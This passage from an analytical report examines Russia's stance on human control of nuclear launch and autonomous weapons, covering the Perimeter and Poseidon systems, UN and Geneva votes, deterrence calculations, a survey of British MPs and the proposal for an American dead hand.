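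### Votes in the autumn of 2026

Russia's general approach did not soften afterwards. In late October 2026 the First Committee voted 150 to 7 to adopt Japan's yearly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, and Russia and China were among the seven (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). Under resolution 80/23, AI in nuclear command was due back on the Assembly's agenda that session, but by late November no report of a follow-up vote was easy to find.

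Russia won a vote on its own AI governance draft in late November, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

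The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from Russian state media, notes that the draft explicitly excludes military uses. Russia was therefore ready to push an AI text through the UN by a divided vote, a year after it had argued that governments did not yet agree on what AI was. A loose definition is less of a problem in a resolution about access to technology than in a rule about nuclear launch, but Russia evidently does not think every UN text on AI needs an agreed definition.

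### Why Russia might affirm the principle and resist the text

Russia's distrust of wording negotiated with other governments explains part of the pattern. It chooses the words of its national reports and decides later what they mean, whereas other governments help to write a negotiated document and can cite it afterwards. But the November vote shows that Russia does not object in general to UN texts on AI, or to passing them over the opposition of dozens of states. It seems to object to texts that others draft about its own forces.

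The explanation with the most direct evidence is that Russia ties nuclear risk reduction to wider security terms and will not negotiate single steps while it considers its general relationship with the West hostile. Russian diplomats gave this reason themselves in October 2025 and again at both of Belousov's appearances. Belousov also complained that the United States had rejected Russia's proposal to keep to New START's limits voluntarily, and a government with that grievance has little wish to agree to smaller measures. However, linkage to wider security terms could explain almost any refusal, and Russia still made its own statement without conditions.

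Secrecy probably explains Russia's resistance to follow-up. The Assembly asked states to describe how they keep humans in control, which would immediately raise the "extremely sensitive issues" that Russia mentioned. A foreign diplomat could ask whether the staff inside Kosvinsky Kamen make the launch decision, and refusing to answer would itself attract attention. But secrecy is a poor reason to oppose a statement of principle, since such a statement reveals nothing about equipment and Russia had published one in April with no apparent harm.

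The most worrying possibility is that Russia wants to remain free to use an automatic mode. A government that kept such a mode ready would find it awkward to accept a text under which no system may initiate a nuclear decision by itself. The wording of the national report is compatible with this possibility, because it can be stretched to cover a choice made before the attack.

The votes and objections add little support to the claim that Russia has equipment for automatic retaliation. The United States, Britain and France also voted against Mexico's resolution, and there is no comparable claim about them. A government hiding an automatic mode could also have voted yes as safely as it could have signed the 2022 pledge.

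Linkage and a wish to control the wording are enough to explain what Russia did, but they do not rule out the automatic launch option. To address that option directly, Russia would have to state that no launch order leaves a reserve command post unless a person there decides to send it after the attack has begun. This would reveal no technical detail. The national report does not include such a statement.

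## How the nuclear position compares with Russia's view of autonomous weapons

Russia's national report does not make clear what Russia counts as human control of nuclear weapons. Russian diplomats have been more explicit about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that also covers arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the end of 2016 they set up a group of government experts, which does the detailed work in Geneva and operates by consensus.

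### What Russia says in Geneva

In September 2026 Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought. He added that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves, and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. These remarks come from a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

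The Russian Federation (2026) described what those forms might be in a June paper on military AI. Russia writes that human control is "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control". A state can limit the types of target, the area or the length of the operation, or keep the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. It can also test the weapon in realistic conditions, train the operators, supervise production and control how old parts are scrapped. Russia presents these as possible methods and sets no minimum, so a state could apparently choose any of them.

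The paper is inconsistent about reliability. Russia lists greater reliability as a way of maintaining human control, but elsewhere objects to discussing "reliability" in international talks on the grounds that the concept is subjective and not legal. In effect, a state could cite reliability as proof of its own control, but other states could not use it to test that claim.

Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, describes the same approach in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). In Russia's view, the commander who assigns and orders a mission is responsible for it, and can keep oversight by planning the mission and being able to abort it, without taking part in each attack. Mako objects by pointing to Ukraine, where Russian forces have hunted civilians with drones that operators guide through a fibre-optic cable and can call off until the last moment. Direct control can prevent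 a machine's mistakes but not deliberate misuse by its operator. Similarly, an officer in a nuclear bunker might catch a false alarm but offers much less protection against a president who wants to launch.

Russia has resisted precise wording on human control. In 2025 it joined Israel and the United States in opposing the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. On 4 September 2026 the expert group, including Russia, nevertheless adopted by consensus a report that requires human control and judgement for compliance with the law. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia and the United States had first weakened the text. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the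 two countries also had a provision removed that would have had people review AI-identified targets before an attack. This account is second-hand, based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, but it is consistent with Russia's public statements.

Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, told the news agency Interfax (2026) that the report fully reflected Russian priorities. He said it was too early for a binding treaty.

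Russia's votes match its papers. In October 2026, 163 states at the UN General Assembly supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Only Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* in The Straits Times. Britain and France, which had voted with Russia against Mexico's nuclear resolution, did not vote against this one.

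At the CCW review conference in November, Russia held up the agenda by objecting to observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. Postnikov's deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, told the delegates that existing law did not need to be modernised or adapted. Kommersant reported that the conference postponed the question until 2028 without agreeing on the legal form of any future document. Vadim Kozyulin, an expert at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the newspaper that Russia opposes setting new bans too early but does not oppose rules as such. He said Moscow does not want rules for "killer robots" to cover highly automated systems that already exist.

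### Four points of comparison

| | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds control | The commander who assigns and orders the mission, sometimes with an operator | The president, with "strict control" by the top leadership |
| When people exercise it | At any stage from design and testing to tasking and shutdown | When the president authorises use, and "on an ongoing basis" |
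| Who judges whether it is enough | Each state | Russia itself |
| Whether an international text may define it | Russia accepted a non-binding consensus text but opposes a treaty | Russia voted against one text and reportedly objected to another |

Russia's position on autonomous weapons allows control by a mission commander, who can be a fairly junior officer. Its nuclear formula gives control to the state's top leadership, which is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, a system built to pass the launch decision to whoever is on duty in a bunker.

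Russia's positions on nuclear and autonomous weapons are most alike in that both leave Russia to judge its own weapons. For new conventional weapons, it relies on the legal reviews that states must carry out under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and it points out in its June paper that states do not have to share the results. It also offers no outside check on its claim to keep people involved in nuclear decisions. A foreign government can learn something about a drone by watching how Russia uses it in a war, but would learn how Perimeter works only after a nuclear attack.

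Russia has conceded more in an international text on autonomous weapons than in one on nuclear weapons. In September, the chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons told delegates that its report specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Russia therefore accepted a partial description of human control over these weapons, four months after it reportedly objected that a passage on human control of nuclear weapons was unnecessary. This may be because Russia helped to write the report in Geneva and could cut what it disliked.

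Russia insists that talks on military AI in general include every state, but it wants talks on AI in nuclear systems to be mainly among nuclear-armed states. In both cases it prefers a setting where it would be hard to outvote.

### If the president switches on automatic mode and dies

How much these differences matter depends on what counts as human control. Under a prior-activation standard, a system is under human control if an authorized person switched it on knowing what would make it act. A stricter standard requires that, at the moment of use, someone look at what has actually happened, decide whether to use the weapon, and be free not to.

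Turkey gave the clearest statement of the looser standard in Geneva. Before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said that Turkey read one paragraph as allowing autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to another United Nations transcript. She also said that the report should not be read as requiring constant direct control. Russia's list of methods is compatible with this reading. The deleted provision on reviewing targets would have come closer to the stricter standard.

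The CCW covers conventional weapons, so neither standard binds Russia's nuclear forces through it. Perimeter would also be a poor fit for the definition of an autonomous weapon in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group, the GGE on LAWS. The draft describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target", whereas people would have chosen the targets of Perimeter's missiles beforehand. The standards can still be used to assess a nuclear launch.

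If the Russian president switched Perimeter to automatic mode during a crisis and a missile killed him in Moscow three days later, the sensors would register explosions, contact with the leadership would fail, and the command missiles would launch without any further human decision.

On the prior-activation standard, the retaliatory launch was under human control because the president had the authority to switch the mode on and knew the conditions. This is true even if Thursday's missile was a single accidental launch, because he did switch the system on, though he might never have wanted a massive retaliation for an accident.

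On the stricter standard, the launch was not under human control, because nobody considered before the missiles were launched whether Thursday's explosions were the attack the president had prepared for on Monday. This is true even if the attack was full-scale, retaliation was right, and the president would certainly have ordered it.

A president who orders an ordinary missile launch in response to an attack bases the order on what he knows about that attack, whereas one who switches on the automatic mode in advance can only predict an attack. A defender of prior activation could reply that every order comes before its effects, and that a president who launches an ordinary missile cannot change his mind either. But the longer the automatic mode stays on, the more the launch depends on the prediction. If the president switched it on only after radars had detected incoming missiles, the gap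 between activation and launch would shrink to minutes, and it would matter less which standard applied.

Russia's list of methods for human control does not settle whether an automatic retaliation mode would meet its standard, because it describes timely intervention and deactivation as one option among many. A living president could presumably turn the mode off. After his death, only the command post staff might be able to, if the design lets them. If Russia required that deactivation remain possible until launch, an automatic mode that no one could stop would not meet the standard.

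### A Poseidon three days after launch

Suppose instead that the president orders a submarine to fire a Poseidon at a port. Three days later the war has ended, but the torpedo is still travelling and nobody can contact it.

The condition of prior activation is easier to satisfy here than in the Perimeter case, because the president ordered this specific attack on this port and the submarine's crew carried out the order. Even if the port is destroyed on the fourth day, that still counts as a use under human control.

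The attack meets the stricter standard if "use" means the launch, but not if it means the explosion, because nobody on the fourth day can decide whether the port should still be destroyed. Most people would probably say that an ordinary ballistic missile is used when it is launched, since so little can change in half an hour of flight. That is much harder to accept for a weapon that could arrive after a ceasefire. The Perimeter launch fails the standard on either meaning, because no person judged the situation at any point after the attack on Russia began.

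Small changes to either system can alter the result:

| Case | Prior activation | Judgement at the moment of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perimeter, automatic mode, president dead | Yes | No |
| Perimeter, officers free to refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Perimeter, officers under orders to launch once the conditions hold | Yes | Doubtful, since they act without judging |
| Poseidon aimed at a port, no contact | Yes | At launch, yes; at the explosion, no |
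| Poseidon that obeys a stop signal | Yes | Yes, while someone can still send the signal |
| Poseidon sent to find and sink any carrier in an area | Yes | No, since the machine picks the ship |

The carrier-hunting version would also come closest to the Geneva definition. The chair explained in September that the definition covers a system if people name only a class of targets and the system chooses among them. It would be different if people had already picked one group of ships and gave the system its position.

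### Whether Russian officials connect the two fields

Russian officials have treated nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons as separate subjects. The June paper covers military AI in general but does not mention nuclear weapons. In October 2025, the Russian Federation (2025) told the General Assembly that the Geneva expert group was the best forum for military AI. Two days later, explaining its vote on Mexico's resolution, it described nuclear uses of AI as a matter of strategic stability. When Interfax asked Postnikov about American companies' warnings that AI could get out of control, including in military use, he cited humanitarian law, weapon reviews and forms of control chosen by each state, but did not mention nuclear command.

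The sentence in Russia's national report does not mention the Geneva talks either. Strategic Simplicity discusses the sentence under the heading of AI and nuclear decision-making, although Russia wrote only of "technological progress".

The two positions are linked indirectly by the argument Russia has used to defend them. In June 2026 it opposed restrictions on AI weapons on the grounds that governments had not yet agreed on the terms, which is almost the same argument it had used against Mexico's resolution. But Russia has not said publicly whether a form of control it accepts for a drone would also be acceptable for a nuclear launch.

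### One policy or two

Russia's positions on nuclear and autonomous weapons can be read as consistent. In both fields it accepts that people are responsible, but it chooses the form of control itself and lets nobody else decide whether that form is adequate. This explains why Russia could affirm in its own report in April 2026 that humans are involved, then object to shared wording weeks later. On this reading, the sentence on nuclear weapons describes Russian practice as Russia sees it without accepting an obligation, and an automatic mode could count as another national form of control.

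The other reading is that Russia holds its nuclear forces to a stricter standard. Its nuclear formula requires "decisive" involvement and "judgment" "on an ongoing basis", and does not say that control may be indirect. Russia could have reused the looser formula from its approach to autonomous weapons, which Mako traces to a working paper of March 2024, but the national report uses different wording. A stricter standard would also make sense because a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, far more than the dozens a mistaken drone strike can kill.

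The stricter reading follows the wording more closely, but the consistent reading better explains Russia's votes and objections. They can both be true, since a government can set itself a high standard and still refuse to let others check it. The stricter reading is weakened by its reliance on a single sentence, parts of which may have been written to answer critics of Russia's deployment in Belarus.

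If Russia ever had to defend an automatic mode, it could use the June paper's argument that human control need not be direct. But it has made that argument only about other weapons, so it would first have to extend it to nuclear weapons. It would then have to explain how a decision made days earlier amounts to human judgement "on an ongoing basis".

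## What automated retaliation does to strategic stability

A government could defend automatic retaliation as safer, even though it leaves nobody to judge an attack, because an enemy who is certain of retaliation has less reason to strike first. Belyakov's proposal in the 1980s relied on this argument. American strategists had worked out the argument and its main weakness more than twenty years earlier.

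### Threats that leave no choice

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn described an imaginary "Doomsday Machine". The introduction to *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn 2014), a magazine excerpt from the book, describes it as a computer linked to nuclear bombs that could destroy the Earth. If an enemy attacked the United States, the machine would go off automatically and nobody could stop it. The orthodox view at the time was that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable. Kahn thought this was crazy, and he used the machine to dramatise that view, not to recommend building one.

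The economist Thomas Schelling asked how a country can make a believable threat to do something that would also destroy itself. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, since that would kill them both. But he can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in to avoid an accident. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In his other well-known example, the game of chicken, two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Both tactics work only if the other person knows about them.

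Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argue that a leader can raise the risk of nuclear war by giving launch authority to junior officers or putting missiles on high alert. But somebody must still choose to launch, and the enemy may doubt that anyone would. An automatic system removes that choice once it is on. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), they quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

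Automation would add more credibility to a threat to start a nuclear war over territory, which is the more dangerous kind of threat, than to a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An enemy considering a nuclear attack mainly doubts whether anyone would be left alive and able to order retaliation. The enemy may also wonder, as Yarynich did, whether survivors would see any point in retaliating, but few governments would risk their cities on the chance that the survivors would hold back. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over territory has obvious, strong reasons to back out, and a machine that prevented him from doing so would remove the main reason to doubt the threat.

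### How likely retaliation has to be

Suppose that an attacker gains G if no retaliation comes and loses L if it does, both measured against not attacking at all. If the attacker thinks the chance of retaliation is p, the average value of attacking is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative whenever p is greater than G/(G + L). So an attack can be a bad idea even when retaliation is unlikely. With G = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Nobody has measured the gains and losses of a nuclear war, and a leader under stress may not calculate at all.

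If officers in a bunker make retaliation 90 per cent likely and an automatic mode would make it 99 per cent likely, the automatic mode would lower the average value of attacking from −17.9 to −19.8. But a 5 per cent chance of retaliation would already deter an attacker who does this calculation, so the extra nine points would not change the decision.

The extra certainty matters in two situations. In the first, the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 5 per cent because he believes that killing the leadership would almost certainly stop the country's forces from responding. The second is an extreme crisis in which the attacker thinks his enemy is about to strike anyway. Waiting then looks almost as bad to him as suffering retaliation, so attacking seems to gain more and risk less. With G = 10 and L = 10, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and increasing the chance of retaliation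 from 40 to 90 per cent could stop an attack.

This gain has to be weighed against the chance that the system launches by mistake. Suppose that faults meet every condition for retaliation in one of every 1,000 crises, and that officers would refuse to launch in half of those cases. The automatic mode would launch in all of them, so it would add one mistaken launch in every 2,000 crises. Over twenty crises, the added risk is about 1 per cent.

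To make up for that, the automatic mode would have to prevent at least one deliberate attack in every 2,000 crises. If retaliation is already likely, there may not be that many attacks to prevent. Suppose an enemy would strike once in 10,000 crises with the officers in place. Even if the automatic mode stopped every one of those attacks, it would cause five times as many wars as it prevented. If it stopped a tenth of them, which seems more realistic, it would prevent more wars than it caused only if faults were rarer than one in 50,000 crises.

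The sum treats a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack as equally bad, which is roughly right if both lead to a full exchange. The result depends heavily on the fault rate, which nobody outside Russia can estimate for a mode that may never have been on duty. Engineers could lower the rate by requiring more evidence before a launch, but that would also make the system more likely to fail to launch after a real attack.

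Schwartz and Horowitz note that someone could also cause a fault deliberately, by hacking an automated system to start a war between two enemies or to stop a country from retaliating. Speed worries them too. A nuclear launch can't be undone, whereas the stock market recovered from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped wipe out around a trillion dollars within minutes.

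### Whether Perimeter gave leaders more time

Yarynich argued that the Soviet Union had Perimeter to avoid a tragic mistake, according to Gizmodo, which repeats an interview he gave in 2009. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to find out whether an alarm is real instead of launching immediately.

Hoffman told ABC News much the same, and said that the system was not meant to deter the United States. He imagined a Soviet leader who has turned it on thinking, "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake." Blair, who introduced the system to Americans as a "fantastic scheme" of doomsday weapons, agreed that Perimeter made a launch on false warning less likely and in that sense "made everyone safer". But he also regarded its survival as a symptom of a grave danger, because it reflected that both countries were still prepared to launch quickly.

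The argument is plausible, but if Khromov was right, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning, so Perimeter could not have freed it from that policy. Even so, a general secretary who heard that missiles were coming might have wanted to launch regardless of the plan, and he would have felt less need to if he trusted Perimeter as a backup.

Perimeter did not give leaders more time to decide, since someone still had to issue the preliminary command before the first warhead landed. There is no known case in which a leader held back from launching because of it. The satellite alarm of 1983 came before the system entered service, and nobody seems to have issued the preliminary command during the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995. The claim that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely rests on what its designers intended and on common sense about how frightened people behave.

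Even if the claim is true, it supports the version with officers about as well as the automatic one, because a leader who trusts a bunker crew to retaliate has no more reason to rush than one who trusts a machine. The automatic mode gives him more time only if he suspects that the crew would refuse to launch. If they would refuse mainly when the alarm looked false, he should want to keep them in the system.

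The same calm could make leaders bolder. A government that no longer fears a decapitating strike might push harder in a crisis. It might also issue the preliminary command more readily, reasoning that the command itself launches nothing. There is no direct evidence that Soviet or Russian leaders behaved this way, though they would be unlikely to record such a motive.

Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a nuclear state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed, though he says it is early to judge. If he is right, a backup like Perimeter could make Russia less interested in something more dangerous, such as software that launches on warning. But this argument works best for a backup that keeps people involved. The governments most tempted to automate, because they doubt that their forces would survive, may also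 have the least reliable sensors.

### What a secret system can deter

The best-known objection to Perimeter is the lesson of *Dr. Strangelove*, that a doomsday machine kept secret does not deter. The film gave the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) its title. In the calculation above, p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, so a system the attacker does not know about cannot raise p, but it can still launch by mistake.

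American officials seem to have known very little about Perimeter for at least its first eight years. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, American intelligence tracked the Perimeter trial in November 1984, when the Soviets launched two missiles 40 minutes apart, but it looked like an ordinary test. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that. Perimeter therefore probably didn't deter anyone in Washington during the Cold War.

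Hoffman and others told ABC News that the Soviets kept the system secret because they thought the United States would try to disable it. Publicity does create that risk, though a government could announce that such a system exists without revealing where it is or how it works.

The objection is weaker today, because American planners know that Perimeter exists and have read that it may have an automatic mode. They don't have to be sure of this to be deterred. Suppose that a planner thinks the chance of retaliation after a successful decapitating strike would be 2 per cent without an automatic mode and 90 per cent with one. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the mode is on, his overall estimate is about 28 per cent, far above the 5 per cent threshold. Schwartz and Horowitz argue more generally that a claim to have switched on an automated system can work as a threat if the enemy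 thinks there is any real chance that it is true, and that a government might prefer to leave the matter vague.

If a rumour is enough to deter an attack, Russia can have nearly all of the automatic mode's deterrent effect without switching it on, and without the added risk of a mistaken launch. This weakens the case for using the mode as a deterrent. Khalin's articles may already have spread enough of a rumour. The bluff could fail if foreign intelligence learned that the mode was always off, but an enemy would need great confidence in that intelligence before relying on it. Because Russia has a reason to hint at automatic retaliation whether or not it uses it, outsiders can't conclude from the hints that it does.

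### How British MPs and citizens reacted to an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated nuclear threat more convincing than an ordinary one. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia, still led by Putin, has invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

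In one version of the scenario, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its warning sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support Britain joining the strikes.

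The researchers ran the experiment on 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Each citizen read only one of the two versions. The MPs read both, in random order, because comparing each person's two sets of responses gets more information from a small group. The first group read an explicit statement of whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed that statement for the other two groups, which made the contrast less stark and the test harder.

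The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat under Putin's control.

| | Citizens, 2023 | Citizens, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% for both |
| Willingness to back down | 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | No significant difference | Support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
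| Chance of a launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The differences are in percentage points. Strong opposition among citizens in 2023 rose by about 9 points from 10.9 per cent, a relative increase of more than 80 per cent. Among the 117 MPs, 9 points is only ten or eleven people.

Citizens in both surveys believed the automated threat more and thought it more likely to go wrong. The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. This is odd, because a simple calculation based on the chance of a strike and the stakes would give the same answer for both threats.

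Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it, and may have backed down to be safe. They also suggest that the MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. The result may also be partly luck, since the sample was small and the automated threat made no detectable difference to two of the three outcomes. In addition, MPs who read both versions could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

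Automation also mattered less to the MPs than whether Putin mentioned nuclear weapons. In the preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz report results for a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning a nuclear strike. An explicit nuclear threat that left the launch decision with Putin raised the MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the vague threat. Handing the decision to a machine raised it by another 0.18.

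In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August commentary, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is a fair summary of the first survey but too strong for the whole study. The effect on credibility did not appear among the MPs, and the effect on backing down did not clearly appear in the second survey. The academic paper more cautiously calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

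The researchers had also expected automated threats to backfire on Russia by making Britons feel more threatened and more supportive of military spending and nuclear weapons. The first survey found no significant increase in any of these compared with the threat under Putin's control. The researchers suspect that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limit.

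The experiment is better evidence about a system Russia could build to respond to conventional attacks than about Perimeter. The fictional system launches when sensors detect conventional missiles or aircraft, whereas Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. In the scenario, intelligence agencies also report that the system is on, which a real government would struggle to find out. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken the threat. Respondents might also act differently in a real nuclear crisis than their survey answers suggest.

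Still, the study identifies a danger that the usual defence of Perimeter leaves out. A country can use automated retaliation to protect itself from a first strike, but it might also use the threat of it to keep others from helping a neighbour it has invaded. Putin would now find that threat a little harder to make, because he would have to publicly contradict Russia's 2026 national report, which promised "decisive human involvement".

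### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States build its own automated retaliation system. They argued that the American command system dates from a time when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, which left the president time to react. They said new Russian and Chinese weapons were shortening that time, a problem they called "attack-time compression". They listed hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and weaponised AI as the technologies that could make the old system too slow.

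Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Lowther and McGiffin's solution was to give AI control over the launch button, and saw "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin described it more mildly as an "artificial intelligence-enabled" command system that would partly address the problem. They added that since 2019 China and North Korea had expanded their arsenals, and Russia had invaded Ukraine and suspended its participation in New START.

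The name Lowther and McGiffin chose obscures the difference between a system that retaliates after nuclear explosions and one that launches as soon as it detects incoming missiles. Perimeter, as Podvig and Yarynich describe it, is the first kind. It allows leaders to decide slowly, because retaliation can wait until after the explosions. The second kind would launch on warning without a presidential decision, so a false alarm alone could start a war. Lowther and McGiffin ask whether the president could decide in the minutes after "a launch detection or nuclear detonation", which covers both cases. If time is the problem, a system that waited for explosions would solve it with far less risk.

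Luke O'Brien replied within a month, arguing in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019) that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". He agreed that Russia was fielding exotic new weapons, but noted that the United States already planned to spend about a trillion dollars over three decades modernising its nuclear forces.

A stronger reply is that the United States keeps submarines at sea that an enemy would find very hard to destroy in a first strike. Their missiles do not have to be launched within minutes, so an attacker has to assume that the chance of retaliation is far above the 5 per cent threshold, even if the president has no time to decide. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion among specialists, says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. It also raises the possibility that AI could one day make submarines easy to find, which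 would weaken this reply considerably.

Lowther and McGiffin could rightly argue that a surviving submarine is useless without an order, and that the command system is the weak point. During the Cold War, the United States addressed this by putting more people where they could survive, for example on Looking Glass, the command aircraft. It could protect its chain of succession in similar ways today, none of which requires a machine to make the decision.

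AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that an enemy could try to manipulate the data an AI system receives, and that making such systems resist manipulation has proved very difficult. There is also no record of nuclear wars on which to train one. These objections apply to software that learns from examples, and much less to a circuit with a few fixed rules, like the automatic mode that Soviet engineers had in mind, though somebody could deceive the circuit's sensors too.

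If Russia and the United States both had an automatic mode, a fault in either system could cause both to launch. Suppose an accidental explosion and a communications failure triggered the Russian system. Its missiles would cause real nuclear explosions on American soil, and the American system would respond to them as designed. At the illustrative rate used earlier, automation would then add about one mistaken launch per 1,000 crises, rather than one per 2,000. Few American specialists seem to want this. Schwartz and Horowitz report that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use, and that even the relative optimists see a substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

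### How Perimeter and Poseidon look to an American planner

An American planner considering a first strike on Russia would have to assess Perimeter and Poseidon separately. Russia can retaliate only if a person or an automated system sends the order and the weapons survive and reach their targets. Perimeter improves the chance that the order goes out, and Poseidon, which Russia designed to go under missile defences, improves the chance that a weapon arrives.

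Suppose retaliation requires both, and the planner multiplies their probabilities. The figures are again invented, and the threshold for deterrence is still about 5 per cent.

| What the planner assumes | Order goes out | A weapon arrives | Retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the leaders nor the missiles are in much danger | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| A decapitating strike works | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |
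| The same, but Russia has Poseidon | 4% | 99% | 4% |
| The same, but Russia has Perimeter | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| A future missile shield works | 90% | 4% | 3.6% |
| The same, but Russia has Perimeter | 99% | 4% | 4% |
| The same, but Russia has Poseidon | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Each system helps against one American capability and does almost nothing against the other. The first row is closest to the present, and in that row Russia needs neither system. This is a reason to see both as insurance, but it also means that they do little to change the American calculation today, as Mattis argued about Poseidon in 2018. The table somewhat overstates Poseidon's value because it counts the loss of a few ports as equal to a full retaliation, though losing New York or San Diego would probably be enough to deter most American presidents.

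The planner can also observe Poseidon more easily than Perimeter. Russia could switch Perimeter to automatic mode without any visible sign, so in a serious crisis the planner would have to assume that it might be on. That should discourage even a limited nuclear strike near Moscow, since one explosion and a broken communications line might meet the conditions for a massive response. A Poseidon submarine has to leave port, and satellites can detect that it has gone. Russia could therefore send it out as a warning and call it home when the crisis eased, but it couldn't visibly turn Perimeter on and off in the same way.

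Poseidon might also affect the American debate about automation. Schwartz and Horowitz, summarizing the case for automated retaliation, include underwater nuclear drones among the weapons that shorten the time to respond. Although the torpedo needs days to cross an ocean, it would explode without warning if the United States failed to detect it, and the president might die without knowing of the attack. Advocates of an American dead hand could then cite Poseidon in support, even though Russia justifies it as a means of retaliation.

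Both systems also give the planner something to attack early. Anyone planning a first strike would want to destroy the reserve command posts and command missiles at the outset, which makes the strike larger and more difficult and so deters it somewhat. The temptation to attack Poseidon would come much sooner, because during a conventional war the American navy could try to follow and sink the one or two submarines that carry it. The navy might see this as ordinary anti-submarine warfare, but Moscow could see it as an attempt to disrupt its nuclear response, which is one of the conditions for nuclear use in paragraph 19 of the 2024 doctrine.
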